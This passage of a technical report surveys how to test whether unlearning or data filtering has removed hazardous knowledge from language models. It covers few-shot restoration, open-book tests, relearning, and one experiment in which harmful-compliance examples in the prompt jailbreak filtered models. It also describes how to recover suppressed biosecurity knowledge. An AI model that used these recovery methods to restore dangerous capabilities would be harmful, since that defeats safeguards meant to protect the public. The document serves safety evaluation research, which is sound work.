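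In the other experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a filtered model more ignorant by training it on false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the technical content with garbled references to school-level cell biology. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. They speculate that the documents made the models more attuned to biology, and so better at exploiting the multiple-choice options, without teaching them correct facts. Some correct facts may also have survived the rewriting, especially in the subtler version, which was meant to leave common knowledge intact.

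Solved questions about viruses could have a similar effect. They would show a model never trained on the subject the vocabulary and the kinds of answers that tend to be right, which could raise its score even if the examples contained none of the tested facts.

### Practice with the answer format

A filter that removes biology may also remove biology exams, so a filtered model might do badly on WMDP partly because it is unfamiliar with such questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training questions. They first filtered these documents with the blocklist so that fine-tuning would not teach the target domain.

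Both models gained about 2 points on the stricter WMDP set, which is 17 or 18 more correct answers out of 868. The unfiltered model went from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed at just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it. Both models lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU, so the examples did not make them better at exams in general.

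If nearly 100,000 practice questions add only 2 points, 16 examples in a prompt are unlikely to add much more through format alone. Any larger gain in a filtered model would more likely come from shortcuts, from general biology or from the content of the examples. The comparison cannot separate these causes because it used only one kind of example. Also testing 16 solved questions on an unrelated subject would have helped.

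The 2-point figure applies to models whose final training mixture already included more than 28 million documents from Flan, a large collection of solved tasks with many multiple-choice questions. Models without such training can gain far more. The small models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* scored 23% on held-out exam-style questions after pretraining and 66% after one pass through about 122,000 practice questions. An outsider testing an unfamiliar model would not know how much of this training it had received.

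### What slips through a filter

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught about 98% of the labelled test documents that contained the target knowledge. It also flagged many harmless ones, and when the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents contained the target knowledge. The 2% it missed could still add up to a lot of text in a corpus of more than 400 million documents. Any document with only one listed term would also pass, whatever else it contained.

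*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* illustrates how much medical text can remain in documents that a filter keeps. A classifier that judged whole documents labelled 18% of them as medical, but a finer classifier found that medical tokens made up more than a tenth of the text in 37% of them. At least 19% of all documents were therefore more than a tenth medical and would still have passed a document-level filter.

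Models can learn from such fragments. The same paper cites OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on English web pages that sometimes quoted a little French. Its developers could elicit basic French from it with a suitable prompt. A tester who knew only that the training data excluded French pages might have taken this for restored knowledge, and in one sense it was, because the weights did contain some French.

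Filtering a domain out of the training data can leave a model with some knowledge of it, and how much depends on the filter. The remaining knowledge can be expressed as the computation needed to train an unfiltered model to the same level. Filtering out whole documents left the paper's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Replacing individual filtered tokens with a placeholder reduced that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth.

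When asked about botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained on filtered documents correctly gave contaminated food as the usual source but named bacteria such as *Salmonella* instead of the one that causes it. A model that had skipped individual medical tokens attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. In a multiple-choice test, the document-filtered model could have ruled out an option about bullying, and an example that mentioned food safety might have helped it further.

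Filtered models also recognize the subject they know little about. Simple classifiers trained on their activations could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model's. For models that had skipped medical tokens, the classifiers struggled to separate neurology text from infectious disease text. A model never trained on a domain can therefore use a topic cue in a prompt to identify a question's broad field, but it will probably have trouble with finer distinctions.

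### Models that never saw TOFU's fictitious authors

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found that TOFU's retain model could answer some questions about authors it had never encountered. Those authors are invented, which should rule out leaks of this kind.

One experiment compared Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on all 200 authors in TOFU with a retain model trained without 20 of them. Each model answered 400 questions about those 20 authors. GPT-4o judged five times whether each answer revealed something specific that the question did not give away, and the majority judgement was used. The model trained on all the authors revealed such information in 98.25% of its answers, and the retain model did so in 23.75% (95 of 400).

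Kim and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the invented biographies. One question asks how Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, inspired an author who was born there. The reference answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The retain model, which was not trained on this author, mentioned its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. GPT-4 wrote all 200 biographies, and a model trained on 180 of them has learned what the others are likely to contain. A model trained on other guidebooks by the writer who invented Tarn Vela might similarly guess that the island's cheese comes from goats.

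That example also suggests that many of the 95 answers came from vague questions, since a description of a lively city fits many cities. An exact date would be much harder to guess. A lenient judge may also have raised the figure.

Kim and colleagues also tested indirect questions that do not name the author. One, for example, asks about the father of a Taiwanese author known for books on leadership. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the target information when the prompt contained no solved examples. The DPO version was trained to prefer refusals.

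| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 98.25 | 15.60 |
| Never trained on these 20 authors | 23.75 | 3.60 |
| Unlearned, gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.00 | 2.05 |
| Unlearned, DPO | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Unlearned, NPO | 8.50 | 3.15 |
| Unlearned, RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 |

On direct questions, all four unlearned models revealed less than the retain model, which had never seen the authors. This matches the multiple-choice results on the Deep Ignorance models, where suppression pushed scores below those expected from a model that never learned the material. A tester who expected a never-trained model to score zero would have concluded that the retain model was the one with hidden knowledge.

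On the indirect questions, the RMU model revealed the target information four times as often as the retain model, and almost as often as the model that still had all its knowledge. RMU had blocked answers to questions that named the author but had hardly affected answers to questions that only described the author. For this method, changing the question distinguished suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge without any examples.

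The other three unlearned models revealed no more than the retain model on indirect questions, but this may be because they became worse at answering questions about any author. On questions about authors they were supposed to remember, their scores for overlap with the right answer fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, compared with more than 0.99 for the RMU model.

TOFU's invented author biographies follow patterns that could also affect a few-shot test. Solved questions about some authors would show how such biographies usually go, even to a model that had never trained on any of them. Its answers about other authors might then improve a little, even though the examples contained no facts about them, so its restoration curve may rise on invented material too.

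### Other filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues also ran few-shot tests on a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models built by a different team. One had trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The examples showed a model complying with harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded whether each tested model then complied with 250 new ones. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable on average than the unfiltered one, so the examples had more effect on the model that had seen less of the unwanted material.

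The researchers suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as a willingness to comply. A model can pick up a tendency from a few examples because doing so requires no particular facts. A restoration test should therefore target a body of facts. Otherwise, a model never trained on the domain may respond to the examples as strongly as one whose knowledge was suppressed.

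The models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* scored around chance on two medical exams, under both multiple-choice and cloze scoring, but the paper reports no test with solved medical questions in the prompt. Its comparison with RMU matches the pattern above, since the suppressed model looked more ignorant than the filtered one until researchers changed its weights. The RMU model was initially about three times as bad at predicting medical text as a model trained on filtered tokens, but it improved steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered model improved much more slowly.

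Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method that falls between filtering and unlearning. They reserve a small part of the network for the target domain. In one experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. When the training text is about biology, only the reserved weights change. Setting these weights to zero after training removes most of what the model learned about biology.

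By this report's definition, the result is an unlearned model, because it trained on biology before its developers altered it. Yet Shilov and colleagues needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to bring biology back to its original level in such a model, which had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia. A model trained without biology and related subjects also needed 350 steps, while an RMU model needed only 50. If a few-shot test detects knowledge that remains in the weights, it should group the first model with the never-trained ones.

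They measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. They do not report how the models respond to solved questions, so the 16-example comparison on the Deep Ignorance models may be the only published result of its kind for factual knowledge.

Filtering is spreading to other kinds of models, where it is harder to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, on the viral genomes left out of its training can improve some of its risky capabilities. But Evo 2 has no unfiltered counterpart, so researchers cannot tell how much of any improvement comes from restoring capabilities it would have had without filtering.

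The filtered models in all these experiments are small, and larger ones may learn more from a prompt. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that sufficiently capable models could learn a filtered subject from the few samples a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in context. In its experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, but the largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, and the experiments did not test learning from examples in context.

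## When the answer itself is in the prompt

If a prompt states the answer, a model can simply repeat it, so a correct reply reveals nothing about what its weights hold. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use "ununlearning" to mean supplying knowledge to a model through its prompt after developers have removed it. Their definition also covers knowledge that the model never learned.

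Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still retains the concept of a cat, along with "big" and "striped", which it uses for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Retraining the model without any mention of tigers would not prevent this, because the retrained model would also have learned about cats and stripes. Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument and examples rather than an experiment, but the argument assumes only that the model can follow a definition.

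The same reasoning limits few-shot tests. Suppose a model finds the answer in its prompt with probability $r$, and otherwise answers from memory with accuracy $c$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r + (1 - r)\,c.$$

An unlearned model whose knowledge the examples have fully restored might have $c = 70\%$, while a never-trained model that guesses among four options has $c = 25\%$. If both read the answer correctly from the prompt 95% of the time, they score 98.5% and 96.3%, so even complete restoration adds only about two points.

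A prompt can give away the answer without stating it. If one solved example dates the harbour on Tarn Vela to 1879 and another puts the opening of the lighthouse five years later, a model can infer that the lighthouse opened in 1884. Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict what a model can infer from harmless pieces of knowledge. A stronger model will infer more than a weaker one.

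The formula also assumes that both models read equally well. If unlearning damages reading as well as recall, $r$ is lower in the unlearned model, and a prompt that contains the answer becomes informative again.

### The same questions with and without a passage

O'Brien and colleagues measured reading and recall separately on their Deep Ignorance models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts in WMDP's biology forget set. Each question had to make sense without the abstract and be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract but trivial for one who had. The instructions fixed the letter of the correct answer and asked for options of similar length, which makes guessing the longest option less useful. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version, and they also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

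The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and slightly below the unfiltered model with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may come from combining the abstract with knowledge in the weights. The instructions to Claude also called for questions that require solid background knowledge, so a filtered model could read an abstract correctly and still lack knowledge it needed.

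The circuit-broken models mostly failed even when the prompt included the abstract. An abstract from the target domain itself triggers the disruption it would need to overcome.

However, the circuit-broken models in this comparison also used filtering, so they had little knowledge of the target domain to suppress. Their failure is evidence that someone trained them against the subject, but not that they ever knew it. The comparison did not include the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, the unlearned model a tester would most want to see.

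Fine-tuning combined with the abstract overcame the unlearning in every model, so circuit breaking had blocked the ability to use the passage but had not destroyed that ability. A tester with black-box access cannot fine-tune the model to find this out.

### Unlearned models that cannot use the answer

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could use an answer in the prompt after learning and then unlearning the material. They fine-tuned two small open models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on TOFU's invented authors, then had them unlearn 5% of the data, which covers ten authors. They asked about those ten with direct questions, where the prompt held only the question, and contextual questions, where it also included the reference answer, word for word, as a passage to consult.

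Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each reply gave the essential facts. On 120 sampled replies, its verdict matched a human's 97.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage it judged correct. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own earlier predictions, but with the unwanted tokens made less likely. PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints.

| Model and method | Question alone | Answer supplied |
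|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, PDU | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, DPO | 13.5 | 55.5 |
| Gemma, NPO | 19 | 81 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 39 | 82 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 37.5 | 94 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen, NPO | 14 | 84 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 38 | 97 |

The methods that completely blocked recall also almost completely kept models from using an answer given in the prompt. RMU did this without a general collapse in performance. The RMU version of Gemma scored 0.60 on TOFU's measure of performance on other material, higher than the NPO version's 0.57. It worked about as well as the others but could not repeat a sentence about any of ten particular authors.

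The failures differ by method. When a passage stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the NPO model generated a fluent answer that she grew up in Tokyo, while the RMU model repeated a meaningless syllable. RMU also failed when Peng and colleagues paraphrased a passage or rewrote it so that the answer required a step of reasoning.

Peng and colleagues compared these models with the model before unlearning, which already knew the authors, but did not give the passages to a model that had never seen them. A competent model should be able to repeat a fact from a one-sentence passage, and the filtered Deep Ignorance models could use much harder passages, but running that control would have settled whether a model without the knowledge could do the same here.

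The forget losses explain much of this. NPO lowers the probability of the right answer to a question, and this carries over to prompts that also contain the answer as evidence. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing the passage's activations towards a single point. If one passage dates the Tarn Vela lighthouse to 1884 and another to 1902, the later layers receive nearly the same activations for both, so they have little information from which to recover the year.

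The disruption can also spread to whatever follows the passage. *RA²* (2026) put WMDP text before ordinary MMLU exam questions and had the models write out their answers. The RMU model's answers scored 28 out of 100 for overlap with the original model's, compared with 44 for a model unlearned with a newer method designed to spare neighbouring knowledge. Pan and Wang's solved WMDP examples had a similar effect on RMU.

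### Context-aware unlearning

A person may want a model to forget their personal records but still use a document containing them when they paste it into the prompt. Peng and colleagues therefore tried to keep the ability to read while removing the ability to recall. Their method, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the forget and retain losses:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(q,c) \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot \mid q, c) \,\|\, p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big).$$

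$S$ pairs each question $q$ to be forgotten with a passage $c$ that answers it. $p_w$ denotes the predictions of the model in training, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ those of the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $p_w$ departs from $p_{\text{orig}}$. Minimizing it trains the model to respond as the original would when the passage accompanies the question, while the forget loss still penalizes correct answers to the question alone.

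With this term, all the RMU, NPO and UNDIAL models answered at least 95% of the questions correctly when the prompt supplied the answer, and recall rose by at most six points. The RMU version of Gemma answered 1% of questions correctly when given only the question and 99% when also given the answer. To an outsider, it would look like the filtered models in the open-book test, which had little knowledge of the subject but could use text about it in the prompt.

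Peng and colleagues also tested models from separate training runs on passages that were harder to use. They either had GPT-4o-mini bury the fact in a longer paragraph or placed the true statement among others that contradicted it. The table gives the percentage of Gemma's replies that were correct.

| Method | Answer alone | Long paragraph | One contradiction | Five contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
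| NPO | 81 | 75 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| NPO, context-aware | 98 | 85 | 65 | 62 |
| RMU | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RMU, context-aware | 99 | 60.5 | 65 | 34.5 |
| UNDIAL | 82 | 69.5 | 60 | 59.5 |
| UNDIAL, context-aware | 98 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 81.5 |

The context-aware RMU model's score fell far more than the others' in the long paragraphs, which suggests that its reading ability was less fully restored than the 99% indicates. A tester might therefore learn more from difficult passages than from easy ones. But a small model might struggle with such paragraphs even without unlearning, and there are no scores for the original Gemma under these conditions.

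The contradictions test more than reading. A model with no knowledge of an author can only guess among the six statements, and would pick the true one about 17% of the time. The NPO and UNDIAL models did far better, so some of their knowledge may have survived and helped them choose. UNDIAL leaves the most recall in place, and its context-aware version did best. The true statement might also stand out by its position or wording, and only a never-trained model could show how much these clues help. With that control, conflicting passages could test whether a model recognizes facts it can no longer produce unaided.

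### A better sign than quick restoration?

For some unlearning methods, it is much easier to detect a model's failure to use a supplied answer than to detect restored knowledge. In several experiments, solved examples recovered almost nothing from RMU models, yet those models fail most obviously when the answer is in the prompt. The effect is also large, so a few questions are enough to detect a model that cannot repeat a sentence from its prompt. By comparison, the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model and the two main filtered ones differed by only about 9 points on the stricter WMDP questions, a gap that takes hundreds of questions to measure reliably.

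A good score, however, proves very little. Qwen with UNDIAL read 97% of the supplied answers correctly, but it could still recall 38% of the facts without them. Context-aware unlearning is designed to preserve a model's ability to use answers in the prompt, and developers of filtered models may want to keep that ability too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a model without dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database that supplies it.

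A bad score also doesn't establish that the weights store the knowledge. Circuit breaking on filtered models is one way to suppress knowledge that a model has not learned, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes another. It alternates ordinary pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a merely filtered model to match the unfiltered model's performance on them. The paper did not test whether the model could use a medical passage in its prompt. If it could not, a tester would probably classify it as an unlearned model, even though its developers had kept medicine out of the ordinary training data.

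So the sign suggests that the model was trained against a subject, usually but not always to hide something it knew. How much weight a tester should give this sign depends on how common each kind of training is among developers.

### Other reasons for not using a passage

A weak reader fails on every subject. To rule this out, a tester can write passages of the same length and difficulty about a control subject and measure the reading gap,

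$$G = R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{target}},$$

where $R$ is accuracy with the answer supplied. A model that reads badly everywhere has low scores and a small gap. The facts in both sets should be invented, for example a false opening year for the lighthouse, because otherwise a model that knows the subject can answer without reading. If it gives the true year instead of the one in the passage, it has shown recall.

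A large gap can still come from unfamiliar vocabulary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the models trained with placeholders had rarely seen medical words, even as input. Models trained with token filtering gave answers to common health questions that were about four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. They might well misread a medical passage even without suppression. Document filtering had a milder effect, and the filtered models in the open-book test read their abstracts well.

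Safety training is a more likely cause in commercial models. A model may refuse to discuss a virus whether or not the prompt contains the relevant facts. A model that lacks the knowledge can still learn to refuse, as the token-filtered models responded better to refusal training on medical questions than an unfiltered model did. A company may also filter prompts and replies, as Shumailov and colleagues advise, in which case the passage might never reach the model.

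The wording of a failure helps to separate these cases. A refusal is usually recognizable, and repeated syllables are unlikely to result from a company's policy. But some unlearning methods produce refusals by design. In *TULIP* (2026), models unlearned with LUNAR often refused, RMU models sometimes produced nonsense, and models unlearned with the paper's own method gave plausible wrong answers, much as a model that had never seen the facts might.

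Harmless questions that share words with the target domain avoid most refusals. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, paired harmful and benign uses of 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, and tested models after four unlearning methods. They scored each model on its helpfulness on the benign questions minus its harmfulness on the harmful ones. The unlearned models scored much lower than a reference model trained only on the benign examples.

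*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests this more directly. After a small Llama model had unlearned the Challenger space shuttle disaster, it was given harmless questions that used "Challenger" in other ways. The version unlearned with RMU produced gibberish for all ten questions that capitalized the word, which a safety policy would not explain.

PDU, by contrast, gave fluent answers to all of these questions, although Gemma with PDU could not use any of the supplied answers in Peng and colleagues' test. A tester who asked only harmless questions could therefore miss suppression that a passage would expose. The NPO version rarely produced gibberish, but two of its answers mentioned the shuttle disaster unprompted, which a model that had never learned of the disaster could not have done.

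## How to measure the speed of restoration

To measure how quickly suppressed knowledge returns, a study needs to test the model with several different numbers of solved questions in the prompt, but most studies report only one. Doshi and Stickland, Pan and Wang, and Xu and colleagues all used five solved questions, and O'Brien and colleagues used 16. A single score at five questions doesn't show whether the model recovered after two or needed all five.

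Researchers who retrain unlearned models have measured the speed of recovery since 2019, and their measures carry over to prompts with some changes.

### Relearning time

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, made small image classifiers forget one class of pictures and then trained them on those pictures again. Their "re-learn time" is the number of passes through the forgotten pictures before the loss falls to a fixed threshold. After gradient ascent on the unwanted class, a classifier got every picture in it wrong, as did a classifier that had never seen the class. But the first relearned the class much faster, so its weights had probably kept most of the information.

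A number of passes means little by itself, because it depends on the learning rate and on how hard the pictures are. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, introduced the anamnesis index, which compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{r_\alpha(M_u)}{r_\alpha(M_s)}.$$

The speed of restoration can be measured with the index $r_\alpha(M_u)/r_\alpha(M_s)$, where $M_u$ is the unlearned model, $M_s$ is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data, and $r_\alpha(M)$ is the amount of retraining that brings $M$ within $\alpha$ percent of the original model's accuracy on that data. The margin is needed because a model's accuracy can stay just below the original for a long time. If the unlearned model needs two passes and the other needs 20, the index is 0.1. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024),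 a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 indicates leftover information.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) argues that timing relearning in seconds, as some earlier studies did, reveals little about how the model learns. It instead proposes a measure based on how training converges.

Relearning time can be adapted to prompts by counting solved examples instead of retraining passes. But retraining uses the forgotten data itself, so it supplies the answers to the test. This flaw would be worse in a prompt, because the model could read the answers during the test.

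### Recovering facts that the training leaves out

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, avoided this flaw by retraining unlearned models on text without the answers, a method they call benign relearning. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related text, then made it unlearn that text. They retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before relearning and "Hermione Granger" afterward.

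Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on TOFU, where a small Microsoft model had to recover book titles that the relearning text never mentioned. In both experiments, relearning brought back the missing names or titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. More relearning did not always help, since success on TOFU fell for every unlearned version after 40 steps. They suggest that examples in a prompt might have the same effect as relearning, but they did not test this.

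Deeb and Roger (2024) generalized the idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They take a set of independent facts, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$. They then retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. The facts in $T$ do not help the model guess those in $V$, so any fact in $V$ that it recovers must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

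Under their definition of removal, a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 only if its weights after unlearning would show no predictable difference had the year been 1949. In symbols, the requirement is $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as an exact founding year but not the century.

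Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama-3-8B on four sets of facts:

- the years of events in the 20th century
- WMDP questions, after removing those that relied on the same facts or tested skills
- groups of MMLU subjects with little in common
- invented birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning

Each test set had 157 questions and each training set 628. They measured the result by the recovery rate,

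$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% after every unlearning method that preserved the model's other abilities. For the invented birthdays, it was below 35% after gradient ascent with a retain loss and after training on wrong answers, two of the three methods.

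The rate exaggerates recovery, because a model that only guesses among four options still has a rate of at least 25%. A rate below 35% therefore means almost no recovery. If the original model scores 70%, a rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 62%, so its lead over guessing is 81% of the original's.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the birthdays were independent of each other. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ in several attempts was 31.2%, so some of the six points above chance may be luck. A few-shot test needs the same check, with facts from $T$ as the solved examples and facts from $V$ as the questions.

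Critics object to relearning time because it has no reliable baseline, and because developers can design an unlearning method to slow down fine-tuning. The second objection also applies to few-shot tests, since RMU makes a model respond badly to examples without necessarily removing its knowledge. Retraining on $T$ can show which unlearned models still hold the knowledge, so researchers can use it to measure how often few-shot tests miss knowledge that remains.

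The design assumes that the same suppression covers all the facts, so lifting it for some lifts it for others. Deeb and Roger tested this by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still answering questions about others. The model's accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83%. They warn that the design might fail if a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model. A few examples in a prompt would probably fail sooner than retraining.

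### Turning a curve into numbers

Let $S(k)$ be a model's accuracy on held-out facts with $k$ solved examples in the prompt. The restoration curve is $S(k)$ plotted against $k$. $S_u$, $S_o$ and $S_n$ are the curves for the unlearned model, the original model and a reference model never trained on the facts. If a model may leave questions unanswered, each score should be reported with the share of questions the model answered.

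The restored fraction is the part of the lost performance that the examples bring back:

$$F(k) = \frac{S_u(k) - S_u(0)}{S_o(k) - S_u(0)}.$$

A simpler version puts the original model's score without examples in the denominator, but the same examples also change that model's score and can lower it. In *AdapShot* (2026), an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters scored 86.41% with about 60 examples, a number the method adapts to the question, and 67.91% with a fixed 256. If an unlearned model's score fell in the same way at high $k$, unlearning might not be the cause.

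The measure of speed is $k_{1/2}$, the number of examples at which the restored fraction of the lost performance first reaches one half. If the restored fraction rises quickly but levels off at one fifth, $k_{1/2}$ is undefined and the tester can only report the longest prompt tried.

The fourth measure is the gain over the never-trained reference:

$$D(k) = [S_u(k) - S_u(0)] - [S_n(k) - S_n(0)].$$

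Suppose a tester has all three models and questions on the Tarn Vela guidebook. The scores in this table are invented percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Examples | Original | Unlearned | Never-trained | Restored fraction | Gain over never-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 26 | 27 | – | – |
| 1 | 71 | 30 | 30 | 9% | 1 point |
| 2 | 72 | 36 | 32 | 22% | 5 points |
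| 4 | 73 | 50 | 34 | 51% | 17 points |
| 8 | 74 | 58 | 35 | 67% | 24 points |
| 16 | 74 | 60 | 35 | 71% | 26 points |

The restored fraction passes one half at four examples, so $k_{1/2}$ is 4. With two examples, the unlearned model gains 10 points, but the never-trained model gains 5 from the same prompt, so counting all 10 as evidence of suppressed knowledge would overstate it by a factor of two. With 16 examples, the never-trained model's "restored fraction" would be 8 points out of 47, or 17%, though it has no knowledge to restore. The fraction can therefore measure suppressed knowledge only alongside $D$.

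Most of the difference between the two curves in the table appears between two and eight examples. Testing prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples covers that range closely with few runs.

### Curves from unlearned models

Two papers from 2026 vary the number of examples given to unlearned models, and their results differ sharply. Diamant and colleagues placed increasing numbers of solved questions, or increasing lengths of plain text, before each WMDP question. With solved biology questions, four of the five unlearning methods (all but ELM) gave flat curves, so those models have no $k_{1/2}$.

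In Zephyr with ELM, the restored fraction on WMDP was 79% when the examples were solved questions from school and college biology. On the 100 harmless questions about neighbouring topics, the same model scored 28% without examples, 77% with examples from WMDP and 93% with examples on those topics. The original model scored 98% without examples and 99% with either set. ELM had suppressed harmless knowledge along with the target, and the examples restored most of both, so a gain on the target questions alone would not show which knowledge the unlearning was meant to remove.

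Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested prompts with zero, five and ten examples. Their unlearning method, also called RepSelect, weakens the parts of each weight update that the target text tends to share with ordinary text. They compared it with five older methods on 95 biology questions from WMDP, with the prompt examples taken from a separate set of questions. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the right answer. The table gives their scores for Llama-3.1-8B and the restored fractions calculated from them.

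| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | Restored at 5 | Restored at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 | 98% | 99% |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 | 98% | 98% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 38% | 41% |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 29% | 33% |
| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 15% | 16% |
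| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

Five examples almost completely reversed NPO and UNDIAL. Format may explain part of the rise, since Sondej and colleagues did not try examples from another domain, but format alone cannot bring a model up to the original's score. This is the closest result in this literature to the quick recovery that the simple hypothesis predicts. However, it does not measure speed, because the restored fraction was already 98% at five examples and $k_{1/2}$ could be anything from one to five.

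Pan and Wang recovered less than a third of the loss in a Llama model unlearned with NPO, and Diamant and colleagues recovered nothing. The strength of the unlearning probably explains much of the difference. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had shifted the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. This left the model almost intact elsewhere, and such light unlearning is easier to reverse.

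The restored fraction is meaningful only if unlearning clearly lowered the score, as the results for the other model, Qwen3.5-9B, show. The original's score rose from 0.102 to 0.163 with five examples and 0.222 with ten, so it more than doubled even though the model had not been unlearned. The version unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain loss started higher than the original, at 0.170, fell to 0.094 with five examples and rose to 0.228 with ten. Its restored fraction with five examples is more than 1,000%, because the original's score with five examples was slightly below the unlearned model's starting score, which makes both differences in the fraction negative.

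Sondej and colleagues used one random draw of examples for each prompt length, so the zigzag may come from the particular examples. Neither paper included a never-trained model, so $D(k)$ cannot be computed from any of these curves.

### Controls

The examples and the test questions must use independent facts. This is difficult with WMDP, where Deeb and Roger found that some questions use the same information. Diamant and colleagues drew some of their examples from WMDP itself, while Sondej and colleagues started from Deeb and Roger's filtered version.

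A second set of examples should come from another domain, with the same format and number of tokens, to measure the format effect. The length has to match because a longer prompt can change a score by itself.

Another set of examples should have the same sentence form as the test questions but unrelated content. The reason is a dispute about benign relearning. *BLUR* (2025) sorted relearning text by its relevance to the forgotten material and found that the model recovered more when the text was more relevant. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text described Harry, the next described wizards in general, and the least relevant was "Lorem ipsum" filler.

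Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two faults in that comparison. The three sets differed in size, so a single pass through each set gave the larger ones more training steps, and recovery fluctuated during training, so the final score could miss a peak. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best scores, the advantage of relevant text largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, filler worked about as well as text about Harry. Few-shot tests can go wrong in the same ways if the examples differ in length or the tester reports only one point on the recovery curve.

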